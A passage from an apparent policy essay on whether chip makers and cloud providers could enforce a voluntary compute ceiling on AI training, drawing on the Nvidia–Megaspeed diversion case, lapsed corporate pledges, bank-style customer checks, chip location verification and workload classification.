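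Better algorithms have a bigger effect. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, while coverage stays at exactly 90% and the world's stock of compute keeps growing at its recent pace. At the end of 2025, the uncovered compute could support 62 training runs, each reaching the ability that required 10<sup>26</sup> operations at the time. It could support about 500 such runs at the end of 2026 and nearly 4,000 at the end of 2027.

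Regulators or companies could lower the ceiling each year to keep up. But exceeding a lower ceiling takes fewer chips, so the regime would have to find smaller and smaller clusters. This is the strongest reason to doubt that high coverage alone could maintain a limit for long, and it applies to treaties as well.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, let users skip the training run. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put them about four months behind the best closed models. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. A compute provider would have no reason to notice a bill that small.

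A ceiling would still help if it bound the developers who publish such models, since each new one begins with a training run, but models already in circulation would remain available. If a developer outside the regime trained and published a more capable model, people everywhere could use it, even on chips that committed firms had sold under strict terms. One large training run outside the regime could therefore undo much of what the firms' commitments had achieved.

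### The firm and the state that would add most

If Nvidia were the only company to commit, Google would be the most valuable addition. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Nvidia 65.5% of the compute sold by the five largest designers in the last quarter of 2025. The chart implies shares of about 22% for Google, about 5% each for AMD and Amazon, and 3% for Huawei. A commitment from Google would raise coverage of new chips from about 66% to 87%.

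A commitment from Google would also cover chips already in use. Google owns about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Its sales terms are also becoming more important because other companies, including Anthropic, have begun to buy the chips it designs. TSMC could cover slightly more of the new supply, since it manufactures for all four American designers, but it could not cover chips already in use.

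Even a nearly complete set of commitments would leave a substantial amount of computing power uncovered. If the four American designers and the five largest owners had all signed at the end of 2025, their commitments would have covered about 14 million of the 20 million H100e that already existed and 32 million of the 33 million added in 2026. With 3% of the new chips diverted, coverage at the end of 2026 would be about 85%, leaving 8 million H100e uncovered. The 90% in the first example is therefore slightly too high.

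No other company could bring in much of that 8 million, because it is spread among so many owners, but China could. Chinese owners held nearly 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. Huawei's 2026 output and another year of smuggling at the same rate would raise the total to close to 4 million, about half of the 8 million. The Chinese government could make Huawei disclose its sales, order SMIC to refuse designers that kept no records, and look for smuggled chips in places that American inspectors can't enter.

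The other half would be spread across many countries, with a large part in the United States. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. An American law could therefore cover neoclouds and private owners that had declined to sign. Other countries will matter more later. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts of announced data centres in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. Most will probably use American chips, so the chip designers' terms could apply to them even if their governments did not take part.

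How much compute China has outside the regime also depends on US export policy. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if it allowed no chip exports to China and none were smuggled. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a less powerful version of Nvidia's best chip, the ratio would fall below four. According to IFP, Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million of the older H200 chips by January. Under a universal ceiling, Nvidia could sell such chips to China on the same terms as anywhere else, and they would count as covered as long as the buyers kept to those terms.

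## Whether firms keep restrictions that cost them sales

Companies that sign a commitment extend the commitment's coverage only if they keep its terms when a large customer wants to break them. No chip company has yet promised to enforce a general limit on AI, so the evidence comes mostly from restrictions on sales to China. The best-documented case is Nvidia's trade with Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose chips Nvidia could not fully account for. If anything, this case overstates how well companies would keep voluntary restrictions, because Nvidia had to fear legal penalties as well as damage to its reputation.

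### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Megaspeed began as a spin-off of 7Road. Cotton (2025), a US senator writing to the Commerce Secretary, called 7Road a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. Megaspeed grew quickly after Alice Huang took control in 2023. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, cites press reports that Megaspeed became the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in South-east Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. From late 2023, American rules required a licence for advanced chips going to any company with a Chinese parent. A Singapore company with Singaporean owners needed no licence, provided it did not send the chips on to China.

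The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang testified he learned of the inquiry that year. Sales to Megaspeed continued, and Crypto News Navigator, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, says the company made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to introduce licence requirements for the region.

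In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. On 24 June, BIS officials inspected Megaspeed in Singapore. The local police were already investigating whether companies there had made false declarations when buying servers. The police interviewed Alice Huang the same day and took her passport, according to the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

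Nvidia says its ban on sales and shipments has remained in place, except for spare parts that Commerce allowed. Yet in November 2025, five months into the ban, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, a newer Nvidia chip, into Malaysia, according to Malaysian trade records. The chips were worth roughly $787 million. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes these figures from a Bloomberg investigation. Even if each chip is rated as a slightly older B200, the shipments equal about 40,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days.

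The reported figures do not show who sold Megaspeed the chips, and a server maker or reseller may have done so without telling Nvidia. But in late May 2025 Nvidia told investors that it had not yet begun production shipments of GB300 systems, so most of these chips probably left Nvidia after the ban began. If so, Megaspeed was able to get new Nvidia chips even after Nvidia decided to stop selling to it.

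The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026) reports that Nvidia is not the focus of the investigation but has received a subpoena. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said that prosecutors found no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or Jensen Huang. Singapore police concluded in February 2026 that they had too little evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but they gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role. They are still investigating Megaspeed.

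### What remains in dispute

Nobody has proved that Megaspeed sent chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing. It says it takes export controls "extremely seriously" and has hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The $13.3 billion of contracts in the Kagi News article's title do not show that any hardware reached China either. Senator Elizabeth Warren alleges that Megaspeed's chips have turned up in a data-centre project in Shanghai.

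Jensen Huang admitted to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips to China, after years of saying there was no evidence of it. He did not concede that Megaspeed was responsible. According to a partial transcript by Decoding Fox News (2026), *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee*, he said Nvidia had compared the chips in Megaspeed's data centres with its shipping records and found nothing to support the claims. But he said Nvidia was only now learning from the press about possible Megaspeed affiliates.

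There is good reason to doubt Nvidia's earlier checks. Nvidia told American officials how many chips had been sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners, and Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 too low. Nvidia also named eight data-centre operators whose sites it had visited, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the products, according to a report reposted by MEXC. Nvidia would not say whether the chips it had found in warehouses accounted for the shortfall.

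Nvidia has also given different explanations for cutting Megaspeed off:

- In November 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to stop dealing with Megaspeed, and that the answer was no.
- In about August 2026 its general counsel, Tim Teter, told a White House official that it had stopped because of the bad publicity around Alice Huang, according to a person familiar with the call.
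- In December 2026 Jensen Huang told senators that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let inspectors see some of its boxes, as Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports.

These could all be partly true. Nvidia might have stopped sales because of a failed inspection and later asked the government whether it had to. But the "no sell" list was private, and Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia cloud partner in November 2026, so outsiders could not have known that a ban existed or whether Nvidia was keeping to it.

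In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang says he believes that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China." A supplier that is slow to suspect its customers can honestly meet that standard. American law requires more. Geraghty's opinion article, *Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips* (2026), stresses that exporters have to ask questions, verify the answers and avoid suspicious transactions. A voluntary commitment would work better if it depended on something observable, such as a customer refusing an inspection, rather than on what the supplier believed.

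### A conflict of interest in the vetting

Jensen Huang testified that he had a sexual relationship with Alice Huang from late 2024 until about early 2026. During that time, Megaspeed made its largest purchases, the Commerce Department asked for Nvidia's records, and Nvidia imposed its ban. He said his business team managed the account throughout. According to a press report cited by Senator Chris Van Hollen, Alice Huang told colleagues and customers that her relationships at Nvidia guaranteed her a supply of chips. Jensen Huang called this untrue boasting.

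None of the records made public show that the chief executive influenced the Megaspeed account. But staff who might have to cut off a customer should not have to wonder how their chief executive would react. Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules would have required him to disclose the relationship and stay out of decisions about Megaspeed.

The Commerce Department stopped its export-control inquiry into Megaspeed after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026). Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) notes that most of the account comes from unnamed officials, and that Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". A lawyer may have good reasons to call a regulator about a client's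 business. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to appear before the committee on 17 December, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026).

Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice-president of global intelligence, and set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Its chief security officer will report directly to Jensen Huang, the chief executive. That may get security problems to him sooner, but of these changes only the board committee could act as a check on him.

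### Whether official pressure came first

Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). One way to answer is to compare when Nvidia tightened its terms with when officials acted.

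| Nvidia's step | Date | Official action around that time |
|---|---|---|
| Asked Supermicro and Dell to audit customers in South-east Asia | Reported December 2024 | Commerce opened its Megaspeed inquiry in 2024 |
| Put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | June 2025 | Commerce had requested sales records in May |
| Cut its list of approved Asian buyers | 2026 | The United States was pressing it over diversion |
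| Told cloud partners to limit Chinese business (the 51% condition) | Reported 3 November 2026 | The remote-access rule followed about two weeks later |
| Announced new compliance posts and a board committee | By 3 December 2026 | Justice had confirmed its investigation, and Congress was questioning Nvidia |

Fortune (2025) cites a press report of the audits that came from a person close to the Commerce Department. This suggests that officials at least knew of the audits, though not that they asked for them. The 51% condition is the only step that clearly came before a legal requirement, but officials were already trying to limit remote access by then.

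The dates alone do not prove that pressure caused each step. Nvidia's inspections may have raised doubts about Megaspeed while Commerce was asking for records. But Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed for months after Jensen Huang learned of the inquiry, and it stopped only after Megaspeed had bought most of its chips. The ban cost Nvidia much less in June 2025 than it would have at the start of that year. There is no clear case here of Nvidia giving up a large customer before the government took an interest.

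### When breaking a rule pays

A simple model of the incentive compares the gain from a forbidden sale with the expected cost. Breaking the rule pays if:

Profit from the sale > probability of detection × penalty

In April 2023 BIS imposed a $300 million penalty on Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, over about $1.1 billion of sales to Huawei without the required licence. BIS estimated that the penalty was more than twice Seagate's profit on those sales, which puts the profit below $150 million. Taking it as $150 million, the sales would have paid as long as the chance of detection was below 50%:

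$150 million ÷ $300 million = 50%

Seagate could also pay in instalments over five years, which, at an interest rate of 8%, reduced the penalty's present value to about $245 million and raised the break-even chance of being caught to about 61%. The legal maximum, twice the value of the sales, would have been $2.2 billion. A company that expected to pay that much would expect to profit from the sales only if it believed its chance of being caught was below 7%.

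AI chips are much more profitable than hard drives. Nvidia keeps at least 70 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct costs of its products. On $1 billion of forbidden sales, it would gain about $700 million, while a penalty in the same proportion as Seagate's would be about $270 million. The sale would be profitable even if detection were certain. With the maximum penalty of $2 billion, it would be profitable on average if the chance of detection were below 35%. In Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling, the share of diversion that comes to light could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, so even the maximum penalty might not make such sales unprofitable.

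The probability of detection also has to include the chance of proving that the supplier was responsible. Nvidia often sells to a server maker, which sells to a data centre, perhaps through a reseller. If investigators have a 50% chance of discovering a diversion and then a 50% chance of proving that Nvidia knew about it, the probability in the formula is 25%.

The model leaves out several deterrents. Export violations can bring prison sentences, which matter more to an executive than a fine that shareholders pay. The Justice Department says the Trump administration has charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. One of the most prominent defendants is Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, who has pleaded not guilty to running a $2.5 billion scheme, according to Fortune (2026). The Commerce Department's fines across all export-control cases have also risen eighteen-fold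 since the Biden administration, by the government's count.

Scarcity also reduces the gain from selling to a forbidden buyer, because Nvidia earns almost nothing extra if another customer would pay the same price for the chips. Van Hollen asked Jensen Huang why Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed when American companies were asking for more chips. Huang replied that America was a large part of the market but not all of it. A supplier may want many customers so that it does not depend on a few, and it may expect the shortage to end. Senator Ruben Gallego alleged that Nvidia's motive was to keep its share price high.

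Breaking a voluntary commitment carries no fine, so the penalty in the formula is whatever the company would lose in reputation, future business or official goodwill. That might be enough to make a company keep a promise that costs it little, but a general limit on AI could cost Nvidia far more than losing Megaspeed did.

### Chips designed to fit the rules

A company can also obey a restriction in full and still defeat much of its purpose. The first American chip controls, in October 2022, applied to chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia's A100 exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the limit. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later sold a similarly modified version of the H100, called the H800.

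This was lawful because the chips fell below the numerical threshold BIS had chosen. But their slower connections were a smaller handicap than officials had hoped. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s by writing software that made good use of them.

BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection speed from the test and adding a measure of processing power relative to a chip's size. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just below a threshold of 2,400, and more memory bandwidth than the H100. The chip was slow for training large models but good at running finished ones. The United States began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025 and agreed to approve sales a few months later.

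Jensen Huang holds that the government sets policy and Nvidia's responsibility is to comply. That is reasonable for a company under a legal duty. Under a voluntary commitment, however, the company would set the threshold as well as design the product. If it promised to refuse any customer who used more than a certain number of chip-hours, it could keep the promise and still increase its sales by making each chip faster. To prevent this, the limit would have to count operations, and someone other than the seller would have to decide how many operations each new chip could perform.

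Companies can also lobby to change a rule. Warren accused Huang of working to remove chip restrictions from the previous year's defence bill, according to Decoding Fox News's transcript of the hearing's first hour. Lobbying is lawful, and a company that had signed a commitment would be free to lobby its fellow signatories for looser terms.

### Firms that turned business away

Companies do sometimes refuse profitable customers. BIS said Seagate's two competitors in hard drives stopped selling to Huawei when the rule took effect. Seagate then became Huawei's only supplier, so the competitors' restraint made Huawei's business more valuable to Seagate. The same would happen in a voluntary agreement if one chip designer kept selling to developers whom the others had refused.

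Megaspeed's largest landlord, Bridge Data Centres, also dropped it as a tenant. Tom's Hardware reports that Bridge was seeking about $6 billion to expand in Thailand and a larger loan for its business in Malaysia. Lenders and investors do not want their money tied up in a smuggling case. A company that needs outside capital may therefore be quicker to refuse a suspicious customer than Nvidia, which has plenty of its own.

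Anthropic is a better example of a company acting without a legal order. In September 2025 it stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, and an executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic gave up those sales but kept its much larger business elsewhere. The restriction also fitted its public position, since it was arguing for tighter controls on China.

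Nvidia's failures eventually had consequences. The board opened an investigation in November 2026, and Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November before being reinstated. CBS News' *Nvidia faces even more heat after Jensen Huang's rocky Senate hearing* (2026) quotes a Wall Street analyst's prediction that "the knives are going to get sharpened" after the hearing. But these events came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and much of the attention concerned the affair. An executive deciding on a sale in early 2025 might reasonably have thought such an outcome too unlikely to worry about. Nvidia's revenue was still growing fast in the quarter before the scandal, and it is too soon to know whether customers will leave.

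### When the limit applies to everyone

Chips are scarce, so Nvidia loses little by refusing Megaspeed, but scarcity would protect its sales much less under a universal ceiling. If every large developer faces the same ceiling, total demand for chips may fall, with no unrestricted customer left to make up for it. A ceiling that reduced Nvidia's hyperscale sales by a tenth from their October 2026 level would cost it about $6 billion a quarter, more than the reported value of Megaspeed's imports over four years.

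A universal ceiling helps suppliers because, if all of them sign and keep their word, a developer refused by one cannot go to another. A very large training run by a known company should also be easier to notice than a few thousand chips passing through a shell company. These effects could raise the probability of detection in the formula, but the possible profit would also rise.

The large clouds would have an even harder decision, because they would be checking themselves. Google trains frontier models on chips it designs, so there would be no sale for it to refuse. Training a model with 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 90 days takes about 320,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of the compute that Epoch AI attributed to Google DeepMind in December 2025. Google could exceed the ceiling by reassigning chips it already has.

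Amazon and Microsoft also design chips and train models. The cloud companies would be policing customers they have invested in. Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are large investors in Anthropic. If Microsoft cut off OpenAI for exceeding the ceiling, it would lose rental income and reduce the value of its own investment.

The formula understates this temptation, because the gain from a forbidden training run may be much larger than the profit on a batch of chips. A company that believed its next model would put it permanently ahead might accept almost any fine. Employees enforcing the limit would have to tell their own chief executive to give up the company's most important project.

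Suppliers without frontier models of their own have a smaller conflict of interest. TSMC, ASML and the memory makers would lose orders under a ceiling, but they would not be giving up their own AI. They could refuse to supply Google or Amazon if an independent auditor found a violation. But they are also the furthest from the data centre in the supply chain, so they would depend on others to report what happened there.

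### Pledges that lapsed

A company can abandon a voluntary restriction, as Google did. In 2018 it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. That year it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. In February 2025 it removed the promise, citing global competition for leadership in AI.

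Anthropic made a pledge closer to a ceiling on AI in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that stopping alone would do little good if competitors carried on. Anthropic had never announced a pause under the policy, so the public never saw whether it would keep the pledge at a high cost.

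Both companies went back on their promises openly by publishing new policies, as they had every right to do. A supplier could change a limit on AI in the same way, and nobody would have grounds to fine it. A required notice period would slow the change, but only if other companies or a court could enforce it.

Anthropic's reasoning applies most strongly to a company acting alone. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon could each promise to enforce a ceiling for as long as the others did. That would answer the complaint that restraint only helps competitors, and it would give each company a reason to watch the rest. But the agreement would be fragile, because one company's departure would release all the others. Google would have the most to gain by leaving first, because it could continue training on its own chips.

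## Whether a gatekeeper can see who is using the chips

Even a supplier willing to lose a customer has to find out that the customer has broken the limit. It needs to know who the customer really is, where the chips are and what they are computing. Suppliers have long checked identity and have begun to check location. They have much less experience checking what the chips are computing, which is the most important check under a universal ceiling.

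### The chips that TSMC made for Huawei

TSMC manufactured Huawei's AI processor, the Ascend 910, until US controls stopped it in September 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a research firm that takes electronics apart to see who made them, opened a newer Huawei processor, the Ascend 910B, and found silicon from TSMC. TechInsights told TSMC, which notified the US Commerce Department. TSMC also stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching part. Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei. According to CSIS, Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. Huawei's next model, the 910C, combines two such processors, so 2 million would be enough for about a million 910Cs.

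Checking Sophgo's name and owners would probably have revealed little. It was a real company, linked to the cryptocurrency-hardware maker Bitmain, and not on the Entity List at the time. But a chip factory receives the complete layout of a chip before making it, so TSMC could tell that this was a large processor suited to AI. It also knew how many Sophgo was ordering, and its engineers might have noticed a resemblance to the Ascend 910. None of this would have proved the chips were for Huawei, but it was reason enough to ask Sophgo for a list of its customers.

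The US Commerce Department ordered TSMC in November 2024 to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List and introduced its due-diligence rule for chip factories. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

The new rule addresses the weakness the case exposed, because a factory now has to account for the chip as well as the customer. But the discovery came after Huawei had the processors, and it depended on an outsider obtaining one and opening it. A gatekeeper enforcing a ceiling on AI could not rely on a similar lucky discovery, because examining a finished model does not reveal which chips trained it.

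### What banks' customer checks have achieved

CSIS and many supporters of know-your-customer (KYC) rules for compute compare cloud companies' customer checks to those of banks. Banks have decades of experience with such rules and spend heavily on them. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software, put the worldwide cost of financial-crime compliance at $206 billion in 2023.

Banks and police intercept very little criminal money for that spending. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system, probably about 0.2%. Europol found that European Union countries froze 2.2% of estimated criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and eventually confiscated 1.1%. The researcher Ronald Pol calculated in 2020 that the whole anti-money-laundering system reduced criminals'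 finances by less than 0.1% and cost more than a hundred times what it recovered.

Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so these percentages are rough. They also leave out crimes the checks deterred and investigations they helped. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed six federal law-enforcement agencies and estimated that 72% of their staff had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that in 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, but a median of only 4% of the reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement. That figure understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search them without contacting the bank, but it still suggests that banks file many reports that nobody needs.

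Some banks also neglect the checks, even though American banks have been under anti-money-laundering laws since 1970. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving $18.3 trillion of customer activity unmonitored over six years.

Compute providers would have an easier job than banks in one respect, because very few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model, whereas banks look for a small amount of criminal money among billions of payments. At late November 2026 prices, renting the chips for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost about $200 million. A provider could spend $500,000 investigating that customer and add only 0.25% to the bill. A lower ceiling would make the provider's job more like a bank's. At the draft treaty's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup>, a run would cost about $2 million, so the same investigation would add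 25%, and there would be many more customers to investigate.

Hidden ownership is a problem for both. A shell company can rent chips as easily as it can open an account, and many company registries do not record who really controls a business. But public records can reveal a good deal. C4ADS traced likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips by combining Chinese government records with South-east Asian trade data and corporate filings. Suppliers could do similar research before a sale.

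Honest customers bear some of the burden. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies Nvidia hardware in Malaysia, complained to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the government's new licence rules added an entirely new layer of compliance for customers who had already passed background checks.

Banks catch only a small share of money launderers. That may still be worthwhile, but the same record would be alarming for compute providers, because a ceiling on AI fails if one developer gets past it with enough chips. Providers have a much better chance than banks if they make the checks, because they have few customers and bill them large amounts.

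### How a chip's location can be checked

A supplier that knows its customer may still lose track of the chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that every resale is an opportunity for diversion.

Nvidia's main tool for this problem is Fleet Intelligence, a small program that data-centre operators install on their servers. Nvidia describes it as read-only software that records each chip's power use, temperature, workload and faults, and sends the readings to an online service. It also checks the identity of recent chips. Each chip signs a set of measurements with a key built into its hardware, and Nvidia compares them with the expected values. A match shows that the response came from a genuine chip with unaltered software.

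Nvidia estimates the chip's location from these readings and the delay in communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the general method. A "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with its signed identity. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the time between message and reply limits how far the chip can be from the server.

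Suppose a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in four milliseconds. The signal can have spent no more than two milliseconds travelling each way. It covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so:

2 milliseconds × 200 kilometres per millisecond = 400 kilometres

The chip is therefore within 400 kilometres of Kuala Lumpur, while China is more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less because busy networks also add delays, so a good estimate needs landmark servers fairly close to the chip.

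Estimates of the method's precision vary. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) attributes to CSET an estimate of about 20 miles at best. Two supporters of a law requiring such checks estimate lower precision. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says about 50 miles, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median of about 60 miles. These figures are for the method in general, and Fleet Intelligence may do better or worse.

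The Foundation for American Innovation expects a location check accurate to within 60 miles to identify the right country nearly every time. Such a check should distinguish Malaysia from China, but it would not distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, which is across a narrow strait. Both have many data centres. The check also cannot detect whether a customer has moved chips from a registered data centre to one nearby.

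Despite such limits, signal timing did well in CSET's comparison of five ways to verify location. Feldgoise and two colleagues judged that only signal timing and physical inspection were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, varying the costs and the number of diverted chips. Physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. They still recommend inspections as a follow-up, because an inspector can enter a building that signal timing has flagged as suspicious.

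Location verification is cheap by industry standards. CSIS reports estimates of under $1 million for the software update and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide.

### Nvidia makes tracking compulsory

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as an optional service. On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the records feed into audits by BIS. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which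 chip generations it covers, or what would happen to a company that refused.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia has not disclosed how many are installed worldwide, but Epoch AI's estimates imply that it will make around 6 million in 2026. The tool therefore covers less than 2% of that year's output, and fewer chips than Megaspeed imported. Coverage could grow quickly, because Nvidia built the tool from its experience running hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service.

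Older hardware will remain a gap. Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper chips such as the H100, but it checks signed identities only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. This restriction may be a choice rather than a technical limit, since Transformer reports that researchers have demonstrated signed location checks on H100s.

A smuggler is unlikely to install Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, so it is mainly useful for showing which chips have gone missing. If a neocloud has bought 5,000 chips and only 4,000 report, Nvidia can ask about the rest. There may be an innocent explanation, since CSIS points out that some data centres keep their machines off the internet for security and that the largest operators rarely run every chip at once. Nvidia would need to set a deadline for the buyer to reconnect the chips or accept an inspection, and stop deliveries if the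 buyer missed it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* explains that the software cannot switch a chip off, so Nvidia could not stop the missing chips from being used.

According to CSIS, critics also worry that a state in control of its own networks could falsify the results of signal timing. This matters more for verifying a treaty than for catching commercial smugglers, who have fewer resources.

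Nvidia probably could have required tracking sooner. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, a 2025 bill that would require exporters to verify chips' locations. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirement "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions, but the November announcement makes Foster's account easier to believe.

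The new requirement exempts American neoclouds, which makes sense if the aim is to keep chips out of China. A universal ceiling would have to cover them, along with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and data centres in China. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, though Nvidia denied that it had any backdoors. A Chinese operator might accept monitoring under an agreement its government had signed, but is unlikely to install an American company's tracking software at the supplier's request alone.

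### What the chips are doing

A gatekeeper can learn little about a chip's use from its location. CSIS observes that a chip in Singapore could be in use by an American university or by a contractor to the Chinese military. Under a universal ceiling, even the customer's nationality would not be enough to determine whether the use was allowed.

Compute providers' billing records are more informative. According to Ansari, they show the type and number of chips a customer has rented, the hours used, the network connecting the chips, and the power and data they consume. Job size is the easiest thing to read from these records, but how well it separates permitted from forbidden training depends on where the ceiling is set.

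| Ceiling, in operations | H100s needed for 90 days | Electricity | Rental bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> (Scher and colleagues) | 320 | 0.45 megawatts | $2 million |
| 10<sup>26</sup> (Biden's reporting threshold) | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | $200 million |
| 10<sup>27</sup> (Aguirre) | 320,000 | 450 megawatts | $2 billion |

The electricity column is based on 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including the chip's share of power for the server and cooling. The bill is based on the late November price of Nvidia's newer B300 and an assumed 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second from each chip.

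A $2 billion rental would be obvious, but a $2 million bill is ordinary, and 0.45 megawatts would barely register in a large data centre's electricity use. Power readings are ambiguous at any size, because climate simulations and financial modelling can draw as much power as AI training. Ansari found no published study of how often a power-based check would mistake other work for AI training.

Software can help distinguish them. Researchers have trained classifiers on records from a computing cluster at MIT, including power consumption, network traffic and how hard each chip was working. The classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model.

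That accuracy is less impressive if providers apply the classifier to every customer. Suppose a provider has 10,000 rentals, of which 20 are training runs, and the classifier mislabels 5% of training runs and 5% of other jobs. It would find 19 of the training runs but also flag 499 other jobs, so 96% of its warnings would be false. The provider would do better to look first at how much each customer spends. If only 50 customers were spending enough to approach the ceiling, the classifier would make two or three mistakes among them, and staff could resolve these by talking to the customers.

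The 95% figure comes from customers who had no reason to hide what they were doing. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers on customers who try to disguise training as other work, according to Ansari, and accuracy falls when a customer spreads training across several providers. Billing records should be more reliable, because a customer who lies about a job's purpose still has to pay for the chips. But splitting the job between providers would make these records less reliable too.

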